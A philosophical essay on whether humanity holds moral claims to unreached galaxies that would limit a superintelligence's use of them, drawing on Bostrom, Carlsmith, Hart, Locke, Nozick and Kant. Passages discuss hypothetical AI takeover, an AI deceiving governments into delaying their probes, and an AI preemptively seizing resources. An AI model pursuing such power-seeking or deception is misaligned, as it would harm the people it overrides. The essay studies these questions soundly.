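# Humanity's moral claims to expand into the cosmos as a limit on superintelligent optimization

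## The permissible superintelligence and the assumption that humanity costs little

Humanity's moral claims to the cosmos are the rights, if any exist, that living or future people hold over stars and galaxies nobody has yet reached. The topic belongs to the philosophy of property, which has long asked how someone can come to own what belongs to no one, and what the first taker owes to latecomers. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every field, could send out self-copying probes and put whole galaxies to use. Because space is expanding, a probe leaving now could only ever reach a huge but limited number of galaxies, known as the reachable universe. An AI that used nearly all of them for one purpose, even an excellent one, would leave little for people who might have gone there later.

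Several writers have assumed that this need not trouble humans much, because a tiny share of the universe would be enough for them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a well-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the prospects and dangers of such an AI. He mentions it almost in passing, in a chapter about what goal the AI should have.

### Three candidate goals

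Bostrom supposes that engineers can give the AI any final goal they like, and asks which one they should choose. He distrusts the direct approach of choosing a moral code and giving it to the AI. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must hold a false one, and people in past centuries enjoyed spectacles that now look monstrous. A moral code written today would probably make some mistake permanent. He prefers to describe the right standard in abstract terms and leave the AI, as the better thinker, to work out what it implies. He discusses three main goals of this type.

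The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that the AI carry out humanity's extrapolated volition, meaning what humanity would want if it knew more, thought better and had matured further together. The AI would act only on idealized wishes that people broadly shared and that it could predict with fair confidence, and it would hold back where those wishes still clashed. This procedure could produce many different futures. In one of Bostrom's examples, everyone receives an endowment of resources to use as they please, provided they respect the equal rights of others, and the AI works in the background to stop theft and assault. Extrapolated volition might therefore give galaxies to individuals, but only if people's idealized wishes converged on doing so. The outcome also depends on whose wishes the AI extrapolates. Bostrom mentions the option of starting with the adults alive when engineers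 create the AI, in which case future people would initially count only as far as those adults cared about them.

Moral rightness is a more demanding goal. The AI would use its superior reasoning to find out what is morally right, and then do it. This would protect the world if humanity's idealized wishes turned out to be vile, and nobody would have to settle whose wishes to include or how much agreement to require. But the right action might be terrible for humans, and they might not choose it even after long reflection.

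Bostrom's third candidate goal, moral permissibility, is meant to keep the moral safeguard while requiring less of people. An AI with this goal would never do anything wrong, but it wouldn't have to do what is morally best.

### How the permissibility model works

Under the permissibility model, the AI first rules out every feasible action that would be morally impermissible for it. From the remaining actions, it then takes one that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. Because the moral filter comes first, the AI would not take an impermissible action even if the human wish for it were widely shared and well informed.

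As a fallback, Bostrom would have the AI carry out a controlled shutdown if any part of the instruction has no well-specified meaning, if the AI's makers were radically confused about that meaning, if there are no objective moral truths, or if the makers acted impermissibly in building it. The last condition requires the AI to judge its own creation, and Bostrom wants it to use an objective sense of "permissible". A doctor who in good faith prescribes a drug that kills a patient with an unknown allergy has acted permissibly in one ordinary sense, but not in the objective sense. The AI will probably know more than its makers did, so it should judge by the facts and not by what they believed. A final clause requires the AI to follow the intended meaning of the whole instruction.

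How much humans would lose under this instruction depends on which ethical theory is true. If ethics consists of a few constraints, such as not killing and not deceiving, and permits everything else, the first step rules out only a small share of the options. Human preferences decide among the rest, which could produce a future that people would love. If ethics is maximizing, so that an action is permissible only if no alternative has better consequences, the first step rules out everything except the best action, or a few tied for best. Human preferences can then only break ties, and the resulting future could have no people in it.

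Bostrom notes that, strictly speaking, the outcome depends on what the AI believes about ethics, and it may well give some credence to several theories. It can't just follow the most likely one, because the same action might be a much more serious wrong under a less likely theory. A superintelligence that thought humans probably had no rights over distant galaxies would therefore still have to take the possibility of such rights into account.

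### Hedonium and the Milky Way preserve

Bostrom illustrates the maximizing case with hedonistic consequentialism, the theory that an action is permissible if and only if no feasible alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. If this theory is true and the AI knows it, the AI might convert everything within reach into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources. This could mean enormous computers running the most efficient pleasant experiences. Neither human brains nor simulations of them produce pleasure efficiently, so everyone would probably die. People would lose both their present lifespans and the much longer, richer lives that a friendly superintelligence could have given them.

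He then suggests a compromise in which the AI turns almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium but sets aside a small preserve for humans, such as the Milky Way. A hundred billion other galaxies would still produce as much pleasure as possible, while humans and other animals could flourish in this one for billions of years.

If every galaxy yields the same amount of hedonium, setting aside one galaxy out of a hundred billion and one reduces the attainable pleasure by about one part in a hundred billion. The number of reachable galaxies may be much lower than Bostrom's round figure, but even if it were a hundred times lower, the loss would be about one part in a billion.

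Bostrom is inclined to prefer the preserve, though he does not present it as something humans are owed. If hedonistic consequentialism is true, the preserve is impermissible, because converting the Milky Way as well would produce slightly more pleasure and the theory requires producing the most pleasure possible. An AI running the permissibility model would then have to refuse it. Bostrom acknowledges that someone who still prefers the preserve does not put acting permissibly above everything else, though they may give morality great weight.

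Häggström's *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) objects even to this modest request, on the grounds that a tiny fraction of the universe's pleasure is still a colossal amount to give up. A commenter in the reading group on the book, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), replied that it would be inhuman to refuse people their one galaxy after they had filled the rest with good. Both treat the galaxy as a favor that humans might or might not get. Another commenter in Grace's thread pointed out that some moral outlooks cannot coexist even in separate galaxies. If only suffering counts, a preserve full of noble struggle makes the universe worse, and how much worse depends on what happens inside the preserve, whatever its size.

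### Why so small a share looked sufficient

Versions of the same bargain have appeared since, with very different numbers. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being out of a given quantity of resources than humans can. Digital minds might qualify because they could run fast, need few resources and feel pleasures that no human brain can produce. The paper compares giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and a split in which humans receive 0.01%. For a utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90% as good as humans having everything, because there would be so much wealth to share. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, proposes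 a larger share for everyday human values, such as raising children or being admired by friends. These values get the resources near Earth, while values that can always be furthered with more resources get the distant galaxies. In the essay's illustrative split, everyday values get 1% of the resources and the others get 99%, and each set of values is roughly 99% satisfied.

Of Bostrom's hundred billion galaxies, 0.01% is ten million and 1% is a billion. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, from the research organization Forethought, gives an example with a much smaller share, in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians spread joy through distant galaxies. The human shares treated as reasonable therefore range from one planet to a billion galaxies. The range is so wide because nobody derived these figures from what people are entitled to. A share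 only has to be small enough to make little difference to a maximizer and large enough that people stop wanting more.

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) suggests that humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, and takes this as a sign that human values are "quite resource-satiable". The preference seems right, but it is weaker evidence than the bargain needs. Both options offer one galaxy on average, so preferring the certain one shows only that people value a hundred galaxies less than a hundred times as much as one. Suppose the value of galaxies to people grew with the square root of their number. A hundred would be worth ten times as much as one, so a 1% chance of them would be worth a tenth as much as one, and people would take the sure galaxy. Yet the full hundred billion would still be worth about 316,000 times as much to them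 as the one galaxy preserved for them. One galaxy would be nearly enough only if the value barely rose after the first, and preferring the sure galaxy doesn't show that it would.

Some people now deny that the benefit a person gets from more resources levels off. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, a 2026 LessWrong post about a scenario in which people own and trade galaxies, argues that years of life rise almost in proportion to the galaxies a person controls. If so, a human with one galaxy could still use far more.

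The bargain also leaves open who owns the distant galaxies before any trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) treats partial moral agreement followed by trade or compromise as the most likely way to reach a mostly great future, if such a future is a narrow target. But people who trade must start with something. In the market between values that *Stratified Utopia* describes, traders start with endowments, and those with everyday values give up distant galaxies for guarantees closer to home. As sellers, they can refuse or hold out for a better price. If the distant galaxies belong to nobody, they have nothing to sell, and the preserve is a gift from whoever gets there first. Whether a sliver is a fair share for humanity therefore depends on who had a claim to the rest beforehand. *Stratified Utopia* concedes that taking almost all the stars "isn't nice", but answers that the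 number of stars is a poor measure of value.

### The argument for a larger claim

Suppose humans do have a prior claim. The argument below combines parts of several theories of property and resource justice. Neither Bostrom nor any of the writers above makes it.

1. Humans hold a claim-right against the preemption of unclaimed galaxies. A claim-right is a right that puts a duty on someone else, and preemption means taking an unowned resource before others who could have taken it later.
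2. A sound theory of resource justice supports this right.
3. The holders of the right include enough people, and they are mainly human.
4. The right covers most of the reachable resources.
5. Nothing overrides the right, and its holders have not waived it.

Therefore, a permissible superintelligence must leave most of the reachable universe to humans.

"Leave" here means the AI may not use those galaxies for its own ends or for anyone else's without the holders' consent. Humans would not have to live in them, or use them soon.

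The third and fourth premises have to be stronger than they look. If the right covers 60% of reachable resources and humans hold 60% of the right, the human portion is 36%, which is less than half. For humans to hold most of the resources, the product of the two shares must exceed one half, so if the shares are equal, each has to be above about 71%. The human share cannot be taken for granted either. Shulman and Bostrom warn that digital minds could have stronger moral claims to natural resources than humans do, which would reduce what humans can defensibly claim.

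The closest Bostrom's chapter comes to such an entitlement is a claim to compensation for risk. He rejects the idea that whoever funds the first superintelligence deserves to own the result, partly because the project exposes everyone else to an enormous risk. He thinks the compensation due is so large that the only way to provide it is to give everybody a stake in the gains. The builders would not owe this compensation if their project carried no risk, whereas a right against preemption would bind even a perfectly safe AI that nobody in particular had funded.

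The permissibility model stipulates an AI that does nothing impermissible, so the question is whether taking the galaxies would be wrong, whoever has the power to do it. *On Owning Galaxies*, another LessWrong essay, calls property rights "entries in government databases" that rest on power, and calls it absurd to expect a much more powerful AI to honor them. That may well be correct as a prediction about an AI indifferent to morality, but the permissibility argument doesn't predict what such an AI would do.

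How much the claim matters depends on the true ethics. If hedonistic consequentialism is true, there are no basic rights of this kind, and the argument fails at its first premise. If ethics is a short list of constraints with no duty to make the universe as good as possible, humans might get the galaxies anyway, because their extrapolated volition would include having them. The right would then mainly protect individuals and minorities, whose share might otherwise be used according to humanity's combined wishes. The claim matters most under a mixed ethics, in which the AI must do as much good as it can without violating anyone's rights. Many people hold something like this view about governments and charities. Under it, the AI has a strong moral reason to convert every galaxy that nobody has a right to, so the size of the human claim determines how much it must leave unconverted.

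In that case, an AI that left people only the Milky Way as a preserve would be doing them an immense wrong, rather than departing from morality in their favor. In Bostrom's hedonium example, humans lose their lives for the good of the universe. Here the loss is to the impartial good, meaning value counted the same whoever enjoys it and wherever it occurs. If the AI has to leave more than half of the galaxies alone, it withholds at least fifty billion times as much from hedonium as the preserve would have. The amount withheld is an upper limit on the loss, since people would presumably do something worthwhile with their galaxies, and some might choose hedonium.

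## What kind of right would forbid taking an unclaimed galaxy

The argument for a larger human claim starts from a claim-right against preemption. The right to explore or settle space that people often attribute to humanity may put no duty on a superintelligence. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) found that people use the word "right" for four different relations, only some of which put a duty on others.

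Suppose Ana hopes to settle a distant galaxy that nobody has reached, and an AI has plans for the same galaxy. Ana could have any of these rights:

| Right | What it means | Ana's galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | She has no duty not to do something. | She does nothing wrong by sending her probes there. |
| Claim-right | Someone else owes her a duty. | The AI must keep out unless she agrees to let it in. |
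| Power | She can change what she or other people may do. | By arriving first, she gives everyone else a duty to keep out. |
| Immunity | Someone else lacks the power to change what she may do. | The AI cannot end her liberty to settle by declaring the galaxy its own. |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) illustrates a liberty, which it calls a privilege, with a shell on a beach. You may pick up the shell because you have no duty to leave it there. Everyone else on the beach has the same liberty, so another walker who takes the shell first does not wrong you. Ana's liberty to settle the galaxy likewise concerns only her own conduct, and the AI breaks no duty to her by arriving a million years earlier. If humanity's right to expand into space is only a liberty of this kind, an AI could take every galaxy without violating it.

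In Hohfeld's example of a claim-right, quoted in Pomona College's course notes, a landowner's right that someone stay off the land is equivalent to that person's duty to the landowner to stay off. But some duties may not be owed to anyone in particular, such as a duty of affluent people to give some of their money to charity. If they give nothing, they do wrong, but they don't wrong a specific person who could ask for an apology or compensation. An AI might likewise have a duty not to waste galaxies without owing it to any human.

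Denying the AI a power over the galaxy, or giving Ana an immunity, would do little to help her. To own a galaxy outright, the AI would need the power to give everyone else a duty to keep out, and it is doubtful that anyone gets such a power just by arriving. But the AI could keep others out without that power by filling the galaxy with conscious beings. Latecomers who wanted the matter would then have to kill the inhabitants, which the ordinary ban on killing forbids. An immunity would preserve Ana's liberty to settle after the AI arrived, but there would be nothing left for her to settle. Only a claim-right would require the AI to hold back before it filled the galaxy.

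### Two people and a ten-dollar bill

"Are There Any Natural Rights?" (French version: *Existe-t-il des droits naturels ?*), by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1955), describes two people walking together who see a ten-dollar bill in the road about twenty yards ahead, with no sign of whose it is. Each is at liberty to pick it up, because neither has a duty to let the other take it. As they race for it, they still have duties, such as not killing or wounding each other, and each has a claim-right that the other keep to them. Hart thinks economic competition is morally acceptable only because people have liberties of this kind.

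In the race for a galaxy, the AI may not shoot down Ana's probes or threaten her into staying home, but it may build faster probes. A superintelligence could follow all these rules and still reach every galaxy first.

One might reply that the AI does interfere with Ana, because once it has used the galaxy, she can no longer choose to settle there. Hart argues that if there are any moral rights, every adult capable of choice has an equal right to be free. Others may coerce or restrain such a person only to prevent coercion or restraint, and the person may do anything that doesn't coerce, restrain or aim to injure others. Restraint includes any action designed to make a choice impossible, with killing and enslaving as the extreme cases. But Hart doesn't count competition as coercion or restraint, even when things are so scarce that one person's success means another's disappointment.

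Whether an AI is restraining Ana or only competing with her depends largely on the word "designed". An AI that converts a galaxy because it wants the pleasure is competing with her. If it seized galaxies it had no use for, to keep humans from having them, it would arguably be restraining her.

Hart allows an exception for extreme scarcity, where he says the distinction between competition and coercion would not be worth drawing. He thinks it a quibble to tell people who lose out and starve that they are at least free. It isn't clear that the exception covers galaxies. People with the whole Milky Way to live in are not starving, but the supply of galaxies, unlike that of ten-dollar bills, is permanently fixed. Even if the exception applies, it doesn't give Ana a claim-right. Hart makes the exception because he thinks natural rights matter only when peace is possible, so Ana's rights would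 lose their importance along with the AI's excuse.

Competition may also need a justification, because competitors hurt each other. In *Libertarianism, Utility and Economic Competition* (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff uses economic competition to argue that a libertarianism based purely on individual rights cannot easily defend capitalism without begging the question. One natural defense is that competition benefits nearly everyone in the long run, including most of those who lose a particular contest. If that is what justifies competition, the justification may not extend to distant galaxies. A baker driven out of business can still buy cheaper bread, but humans would get nothing from a galaxy of hedonium they could never visit.

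### The law-abiding paperclip makers

Suppose an AI follows all the rules of the race and ends up with nearly everything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar case in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). Clippy is a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips, and Carlsmith separates two fears about it. It might kill everyone, steal their belongings and overthrow their governments. It might also gain enough power to steer the future according to its values, leaving almost nothing of worth. Existing moral and political norms are very clear about killing and stealing, and they permit people to defend themselves by force. They are much less clear about an AI that comes to steer the future without killing or stealing.

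To make the point, Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips appearing in the sixties, in a liberal society much like today's. They are kind, obey the law, and spend their own money on paperclips, which they stack in boxes in their backyards. By liberal standards this is their own business, like collecting stamps or listening to noise music. But they are also smarter, more productive and better coordinated than everyone else. They trade honestly and make other people richer, and within a few decades they are on course to have more power than all other groups combined. Carlsmith stipulates that they will never turn on anybody. Everyone else will keep a secure backyard, very large by present standards, while most of the resources of the future go into paperclips.

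He considers this outcome a catastrophic waste, but very different from murder and theft, and he says that distant galaxies are "not, in any meaningful sense, 'ours'". He compares the dispute to two countries racing to settle uninhabited territory. He adds in his notes that, given the history of colonialism, it matters a great deal whether the territory is really uninhabited, and that land use is not trivial, since many human and animal lineages have died out for lack of land.

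Carlsmith's remark that the galaxies aren't ours is this literature's most direct denial of the first premise, although he does not argue for it at length. The story gives him only limited support. It makes the loss of the galaxies feel terrible, but largely because paperclips are worthless. If the sect filled the galaxies with happy minds, someone who cared only about the impartial good might welcome its success. Any remaining complaint would have to rest on what the sect owed the others. A permissible superintelligence resembles this second version, because it would presumably pursue something better than paperclips.

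The sect got rich by buying things from owners who agreed to sell and gained from the sale, but an AI that reaches an unclaimed galaxy has no owner to buy it from. Carlsmith appeals to norms that protect what people have legally and ethically acquired, and he admits that it is hard to say when something becomes someone's. He also leaves open whether a society might tax rich paperclip makers to benefit people with less. His story gives a good reason to tolerate strange uses of one's own property, but it doesn't settle whether the first arrival may keep everything it can reach.

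### Power and permission

Carlsmith remarks that, in the usual account of an AI takeover, only hard power and ethics can make a boundary hold. People who scoff at owning galaxies usually have hard power in mind. The LessWrong essay that dismissed property rights as database entries cites the Aztecs as a warning, because the Spanish had more power and took their gold. *Dos Capital*, an essay on wealth in a world with advanced AI, similarly asks why anyone should expect private property to stay safe indefinitely at the scale of galaxies when it isn't entirely safe on Earth.

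These forecasts may be right, but they don't establish what duties a permissible AI has. The Aztec example even suggests that people can keep a claim after losing the power to enforce it. Most people now believe that the conquerors wronged the Aztecs, and the conquerors could hardly have done so if the Aztecs' claim to their gold had ended when they were defeated.

The first premise needs a moral right that people have whatever the law says. Hart's equal right to be free is meant to be such a right, because people have it without belonging to a particular society and no one's decision creates it. A human claim based on title deeds or company shares would face a serious problem if property exists only where laws and institutions create it. There would then be no facts about who owns the galaxies, and a perfectly moral AI would have no ownership claims to respect.

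According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that moral rights to goods and services, such as health care, face a problem when there are no institutions. Nobody in particular has the job of providing the care, so it is unclear who violates the right when a patient goes without. Rights against assault avoid this problem because everyone can simply refrain. A right against preemption avoids it too, since it requires the AI to refrain from taking something, and it is clear who would violate it. It is less clear how many galaxies the AI should leave, and which ones.

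Guive Assadi makes the opposite forecast about AI and property. In AXRP's podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he proposes that humans give AIs property rights. He argues that AIs would then come to rely on the property system, so stealing from humans or killing them would undermine something very valuable to the AIs themselves. In *The case for AI property rights*, he adds that expropriation is unattractive even when it would be easy, because everyone fears being next. If he is right, houses and shares would be safe. But unclaimed galaxies don't belong to anyone, so AIs could take all of them without stealing, leaving humans with only the part of the cosmos they had already reached.

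### Interests and choices

Philosophers disagree about what a claim-right does for the person who holds it, which affects what a right to the galaxies could look like. On the interest theory, rights serve the holder's interests. In legal philosopher Joseph Raz's version, a person has a right if some aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason to hold others under a duty. On the choice theory, or will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, so the holder can either insist on its performance or waive it.

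Hart defends the choice theory with the example of a man who promises a friend to look after the friend's elderly mother while the friend is away. The mother benefits, but Hart thinks the right belongs to the friend, who received the promise and can cancel it. For the same reason, he would not say that babies or animals have rights, though he agrees that mistreating them is wrong. Critics answer that babies plainly have a right not to be tortured, and that nobody seems able to give up some of the most important rights, such as the right against enslavement.

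If the choice theory is correct, Ana's right to a galaxy would let her decide what the AI does there. She could keep it out, invite it in or sell her consent, without having to show that she needed the galaxy or would use it well. This would be a strong right, but the theory does not easily cover people who cannot yet make such decisions, which is a severe limitation if most of the people who might want galaxies have not been born. The theory also requires a justification for limiting the AI's freedom. According to Pomona College's explanation of Hart's view, this must come from something the parties did, a relationship between them, or everyone's equal right to be free. The AI has promised Ana nothing and may have no special relationship with her, so her best argument is that freedom would be badly unequal if one agent controlled nearly all the matter within reach.

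The interest theory can more easily include babies, and perhaps future people. Its weakness is that having an interest in something isn't enough to give you a right to it. If your spouse wins the lottery, you may have a huge interest in the payout, but the lottery owes the money to your spouse. Similarly, humans could gain a great deal if an AI left them ten billion galaxies, but that doesn't mean the AI owes them those galaxies.

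On Raz's version, the interest must be strong enough to justify the duty, and the interest in more galaxies may weaken as their number grows. Suppose again that the value of galaxies to humanity rises with the square root of their number. The ten-billionth galaxy would then add about 1/200,000 as much value as the first, but the AI would give up the same amount of hedonium for each galaxy it left alone. An interest that easily justifies reserving the Milky Way could therefore be much too weak to justify reserving most of the reachable universe. This problem goes away if the value of galaxies to people doesn't level off, so the dispute over human satiability matters for rights as well as for bargains.

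Some interest theorists avoid comparing strengths in this way. The philosopher Matthew Kramer holds that a right need only do something for its holder that would typically be in the interests of a being of that type, and that its justification can come from elsewhere. A right to a galaxy easily passes this test. But the theory then only describes what such a right would be like if humans had one, and believing that they do requires a separate reason.

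### Making preemption a wrong

A claim-right against all preemption would be too strong, because it would bind humans as well as the AI. If every person had such a right over every unclaimed galaxy, Ana could settle nowhere without everyone else's consent, since her arrival would preempt them just as the AI's would. A single refusal would keep a galaxy empty forever. Giving the right to humanity as a group would avoid the deadlock, since the group could allow Ana to go. But defenders would then have to explain why one group may shut out the AI, and whoever would have benefited from its work, when neither of Hart's walkers could shut out the other. A believable right has to forbid some ways of getting there first and permit others. Small changes to the ten-dollar bill case suggest where the line might fall.

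One walker might trip the other, or lie that the bill is fake. The loser could complain about the trick despite having no right to the money. The legal scholar Nicolas Cornell argues in *Competition Wrongs* that markets are full of such cases. A business that loses customers, employees or its reputation to a rival's illicit tactics has been wronged, even though it had no underlying right to keep them. If he is correct, an AI could wrong humans by how it raced for the galaxies, for example by deceiving governments into delaying their own probes, even if humans had no claim to the galaxies. But a permissible AI would avoid such tricks anyway, and a ban on cheating doesn't reserve any galaxies for humans if the AI can win honestly by being much faster.

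Need is a more promising addition. If one walker is starving and the other is comfortable, it seems wrong for the comfortable one to sprint ahead and pocket the bill. Medieval writers already debated whether the poor had a right to take what they needed from the surplus of the rich. That right was a liberty, meaning the poor did no wrong by taking. A claim-right based on need would go further and oblige the AI to leave humans what they required. Humans would then be owed the preserve, which is more than Bostrom asked for. But human needs would be met long before the galaxies ran out, unless populations grow enormously or each person really needs more and more resources to have a good life.

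If the bill had instead fallen from a purse the two walkers own together, each would already have a claim to half the money, and whoever picked it up would owe the other five dollars, no matter who was faster. Similarly, if humans had a prior share of the universe, an AI that took everything would be taking what was partly theirs, even if no human ever built a probe. This would be the firmest basis for the first premise but also the hardest to establish, because nobody bought or made the galaxies, so the claim that they are jointly owned needs an argument. The right would normally be to a certain amount, so Ana could demand that the AI leave her share somewhere, but she couldn't insist on one galaxy rather than another just as good.

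Finally, the faster walker might pick up every bill on every road, forever. No single pickup seems to wrong anyone, since there is always another bill further on, but the slower walker can still object to the whole. John Locke, who thought that people come to own unowned things by working on them, required them to leave enough for others, and a superintelligence could break that condition without jostling anyone. To meet it, the AI would have to stop somewhere, though it would not have to give up any particular galaxy. The stopping point depends on how much is enough and for how many people.

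## First appropriation and the duty to leave enough for others

A right against preemption needs a theory of property to support it. Theories of original appropriation explain how something unowned first becomes someone's property. They generally favor whoever arrives first, which in a race for the galaxies would be the superintelligence. But most of them also limit what the first arrival may take, and those limits might protect people who come later.

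The political philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation* (1985), explains why first appropriation matters so much. Markets only transfer existing titles, so a sale is no more legitimate than the seller's title. Everything that people now own privately was once unowned, or was made from something that was, and at some point someone took it. On Earth, most of this happened long ago. No one yet owns the distant galaxies, so an AI could still ensure that their first appropriation is just.

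### Mixing labor with a galaxy

Locke, in his *Second Treatise* (1689), starts from the belief that God gave the Earth to humankind in common. He then has to explain how one person can come to own part of it. A hungry man who picks up acorns under an oak has to make them his own to eat them, and if he first needed the consent of all mankind, he would starve. Locke argues that everyone owns his own person, and therefore his labor. By gathering the acorns, the man joins his labor to them, and nobody else then has a right to them, at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others". Likewise, a man owns as much land as he tills, plants, improves and can use the product of.

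Locke adds that people may take only what they can use before it spoils, and that anything beyond this belongs to others. He didn't expect these limits to cause much trouble, because "No Mans Labour could subdue, or appropriate all". This was a safe assumption about farmers, but self-copying probes could multiply until they had worked on everything within reach. An AI maximizing hedonium would also have a use for every star, so the spoilage limit wouldn't stop it from taking the whole reachable universe.

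On Locke's theory, nobody owns a galaxy that nobody has visited. Ana may have watched it through a telescope for years and planned her settlement, but she hasn't done any work on it. She can appeal only to God's original gift to humankind. If that gift included the heavens, humans would have a common right to them that an AI might lack. But Locke wrote only of the Earth, and the argument would do little to persuade anyone who doesn't share his theology.

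In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defense of private property and minimal government, the American philosopher Robert Nozick questions the idea that people come to own things by mixing their labor with them. He asks whether a private astronaut who clears a place on Mars comes to own that plot, the whole planet or the whole uninhabited universe. Someone who fences off land would presumably own only the fence and the ground right under it. Nozick also asks why mixing what you own with what you don't own should gain you anything. If he pours a can of his tomato juice into the sea and it spreads evenly through the water, he has wasted the juice and doesn't seem to have acquired the sea.

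The Mars question would limit an AI only briefly. One probe on one asteroid wouldn't make a galaxy anyone's property, but the probe's descendants could later work on every other star in that galaxy. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could cross a galaxy as wide as the Milky Way in about a million years, which is short compared with the journey to most reachable galaxies.

The tomato juice example is a more serious problem, because it suggests that labor might not create a title at all. A defender could reply that labor usually makes things more valuable, and that people deserve the value they create. Nozick asks why they should get the whole object and not just the added value. He also wonders whether people who made things without effort, like the cartoon characters in *Yellow Submarine* who trail flowers behind them, would have a weaker claim to what they made. An AI's probes might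 work just as effortlessly. If the AI deserved only the value it added, it would own the arrangement of the hedonium but owe something for the stars it started with. Nozick thinks nobody has devised a workable scheme for limiting ownership to added value, and we couldn't work out from labor alone whom the AI would owe.

David Schmidtz, in *Property*, keeps part of Locke's idea without the metaphor of mixing labor with land. If Bob alone has cleared and planted a field, only Bob can harvest it without seizing what someone else's work produced, so he has the least obstructed claim. This seems right, but it helps the AI more than Ana. Before anyone has worked in a galaxy, nobody's claim obstructs anyone else's, so the AI has no reason to stay away. Once the AI has transformed the galaxy, the AI's claim is the least obstructed.

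### Getting there first

A simpler theory leaves out labor and gives an unowned thing to whoever takes possession of it first. The common law follows this rule, but the casebook chapter *Allocation* warns that reasonable people may differ over what counts as possession, or even as being first. Schmidtz gives the example of whaling communities. In some, a whaler owned a whale as soon as he had fatally harpooned it, because the whales there were too dangerous or difficult to attach to a boat. Where the whales were slow and docile, he had to fasten the whale to his boat first. It is equally unclear whether a probe takes possession of a galaxy when it sets out, when it arrives or when it has built something there.

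Jean-Jacques Rousseau mocks the idea that a declaration is enough to claim land. In *Real Property*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he describes the explorer Balboa standing on the shore and claiming the South Seas and South America for the Spanish crown. If that were enough, Rousseau writes, the king could have taken possession of the whole universe from his apartment. Rousseau lets a first occupier claim land only if nobody lives there yet, he takes only what he needs to subsist, and he works the land instead of performing an empty ceremony. The Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, in *The Law of Nations* (1758), similarly denies that a nation can acquire uninhabited countries that it neither settles nor uses.

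Neither Rousseau nor Vattel would let humans reserve galaxies just by mapping them. Rousseau's limit to subsistence would also stop an AI from taking much for itself, but Vattel's limit to actual use wouldn't, because a superintelligence could use everything. Vattel used his rule to argue that Europeans could lawfully settle American land that its inhabitants did not constantly use, and confine those inhabitants "within narrower limits", although he praised the Puritans and William Penn for buying the land anyway. An AI that reasoned this way might even take the thinly settled parts of a human galaxy.

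### Kant and the need for agreement

Immanuel Kant also gives priority to the first taker, but he denies that taking something can by itself put a duty on everyone else. In *Science of Right* (1797), he divides acquisition into three elements. You seize something that belongs to no one, you declare that others may not use it, and a common will, uniting everyone concerned, makes your declaration binding. You can do the first two alone, but you can't supply the common will, because one person's decision cannot give others a duty they would not otherwise have had.

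Kant concludes that people acquire things only provisionally until they live under a common legal order. He still considers this a real form of acquisition, which others should respect in the meantime. But people may compel one another to enter a legal order that can make their holdings final, and holdings can become final only under an original contract that includes the whole human race. J. P. Messina (2019) argues in *Kant's Provisionality Thesis* that on Kant's mature view, acquired rights in a world like ours are always provisional, even where a state exists.

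An AI whose probes reached a galaxy first would therefore hold it subject to a later agreement. That makes sense for a field, which the parties can later assign to someone else, but much less sense for hedonium, which nobody could rightly clear away for Ana. So a permissible AI that accepted Kant's theory would have to seek agreement before it converted anything.

How far Kant's argument extends into space is uncertain. He thinks people originally share possession of the land because the Earth is a globe, where they can't keep spreading out without affecting one another. On an infinite plain, they could have scattered and never formed a community. The expanding universe resembles the plain in one way, because settlers in sufficiently distant galaxies could never meet or communicate again. But the humans and the AI start out on the same planet and want the same galaxies, so they still affect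 one another when they decide who goes where.

Kant would not let humans keep the galaxies empty forever, because he denies that people may block each other from taking possession and so leave land permanently ownerless. He also thinks that possession requires no cultivation and extends as far as the holder can defend it, which would favor a superintelligence. Yet he condemns colonists who took inhabited land on the excuse that large regions would otherwise have stayed empty. He says this makes a good end justify any means. An AI likewise couldn't justify taking human worlds by the pleasure it would produce there. It would owe humans a say in how the empty galaxies are divided, but not any particular number of them.

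A small part of such a legal order already exists. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes the exploration and use of space the "province of all mankind" and forbids nations to claim sovereignty there on a first-come basis, but leaves them free to explore and use it. Mocrei-Rebrean (2022), in *The Lockean Proviso and Orbital Sustainability*, finds fair access and free use hard to reconcile even in Earth orbit, where debris from today's satellites could reduce what future generations can do. The tension would be far worse if one user could consume whole galaxies.

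### Whose probes are they?

The AI's probes might be working for somebody else. Locke says that the grass his horse has bitten and "the Turfs my Servant has cut" become his property, just as the ore he has dug himself does. He treats the labor of the horse and the servant as his own. If an AI is like the horse or the servant, whoever it works for acquires the galaxy.

An AI working for a company would acquire galaxies for the company's owners. A few humans would then own nearly everything, and everyone else would have as little as if the AI had kept the galaxies. The company would also have the duty to leave enough for others, just as Locke would still have had that duty if he had sent a thousand servants to cut turf.

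The permissibility model is a harder case. If following humanity's extrapolated volition makes humanity the AI's master, then humanity would come to own every galaxy the probes worked on, and the AI would need humanity's consent to make hedonium there. Humans wouldn't even need a right against preemption, because their own servant would have reached the galaxies first on their behalf. But if ethics requires maximizing the good, humanity's wishes only decide between equally good options, and the AI could say that it had sent the probes on behalf of the impartial good from the beginning. Humanity would then presumably not own the galaxies, just as a master presumably doesn't own the turf a servant cuts on his day off.

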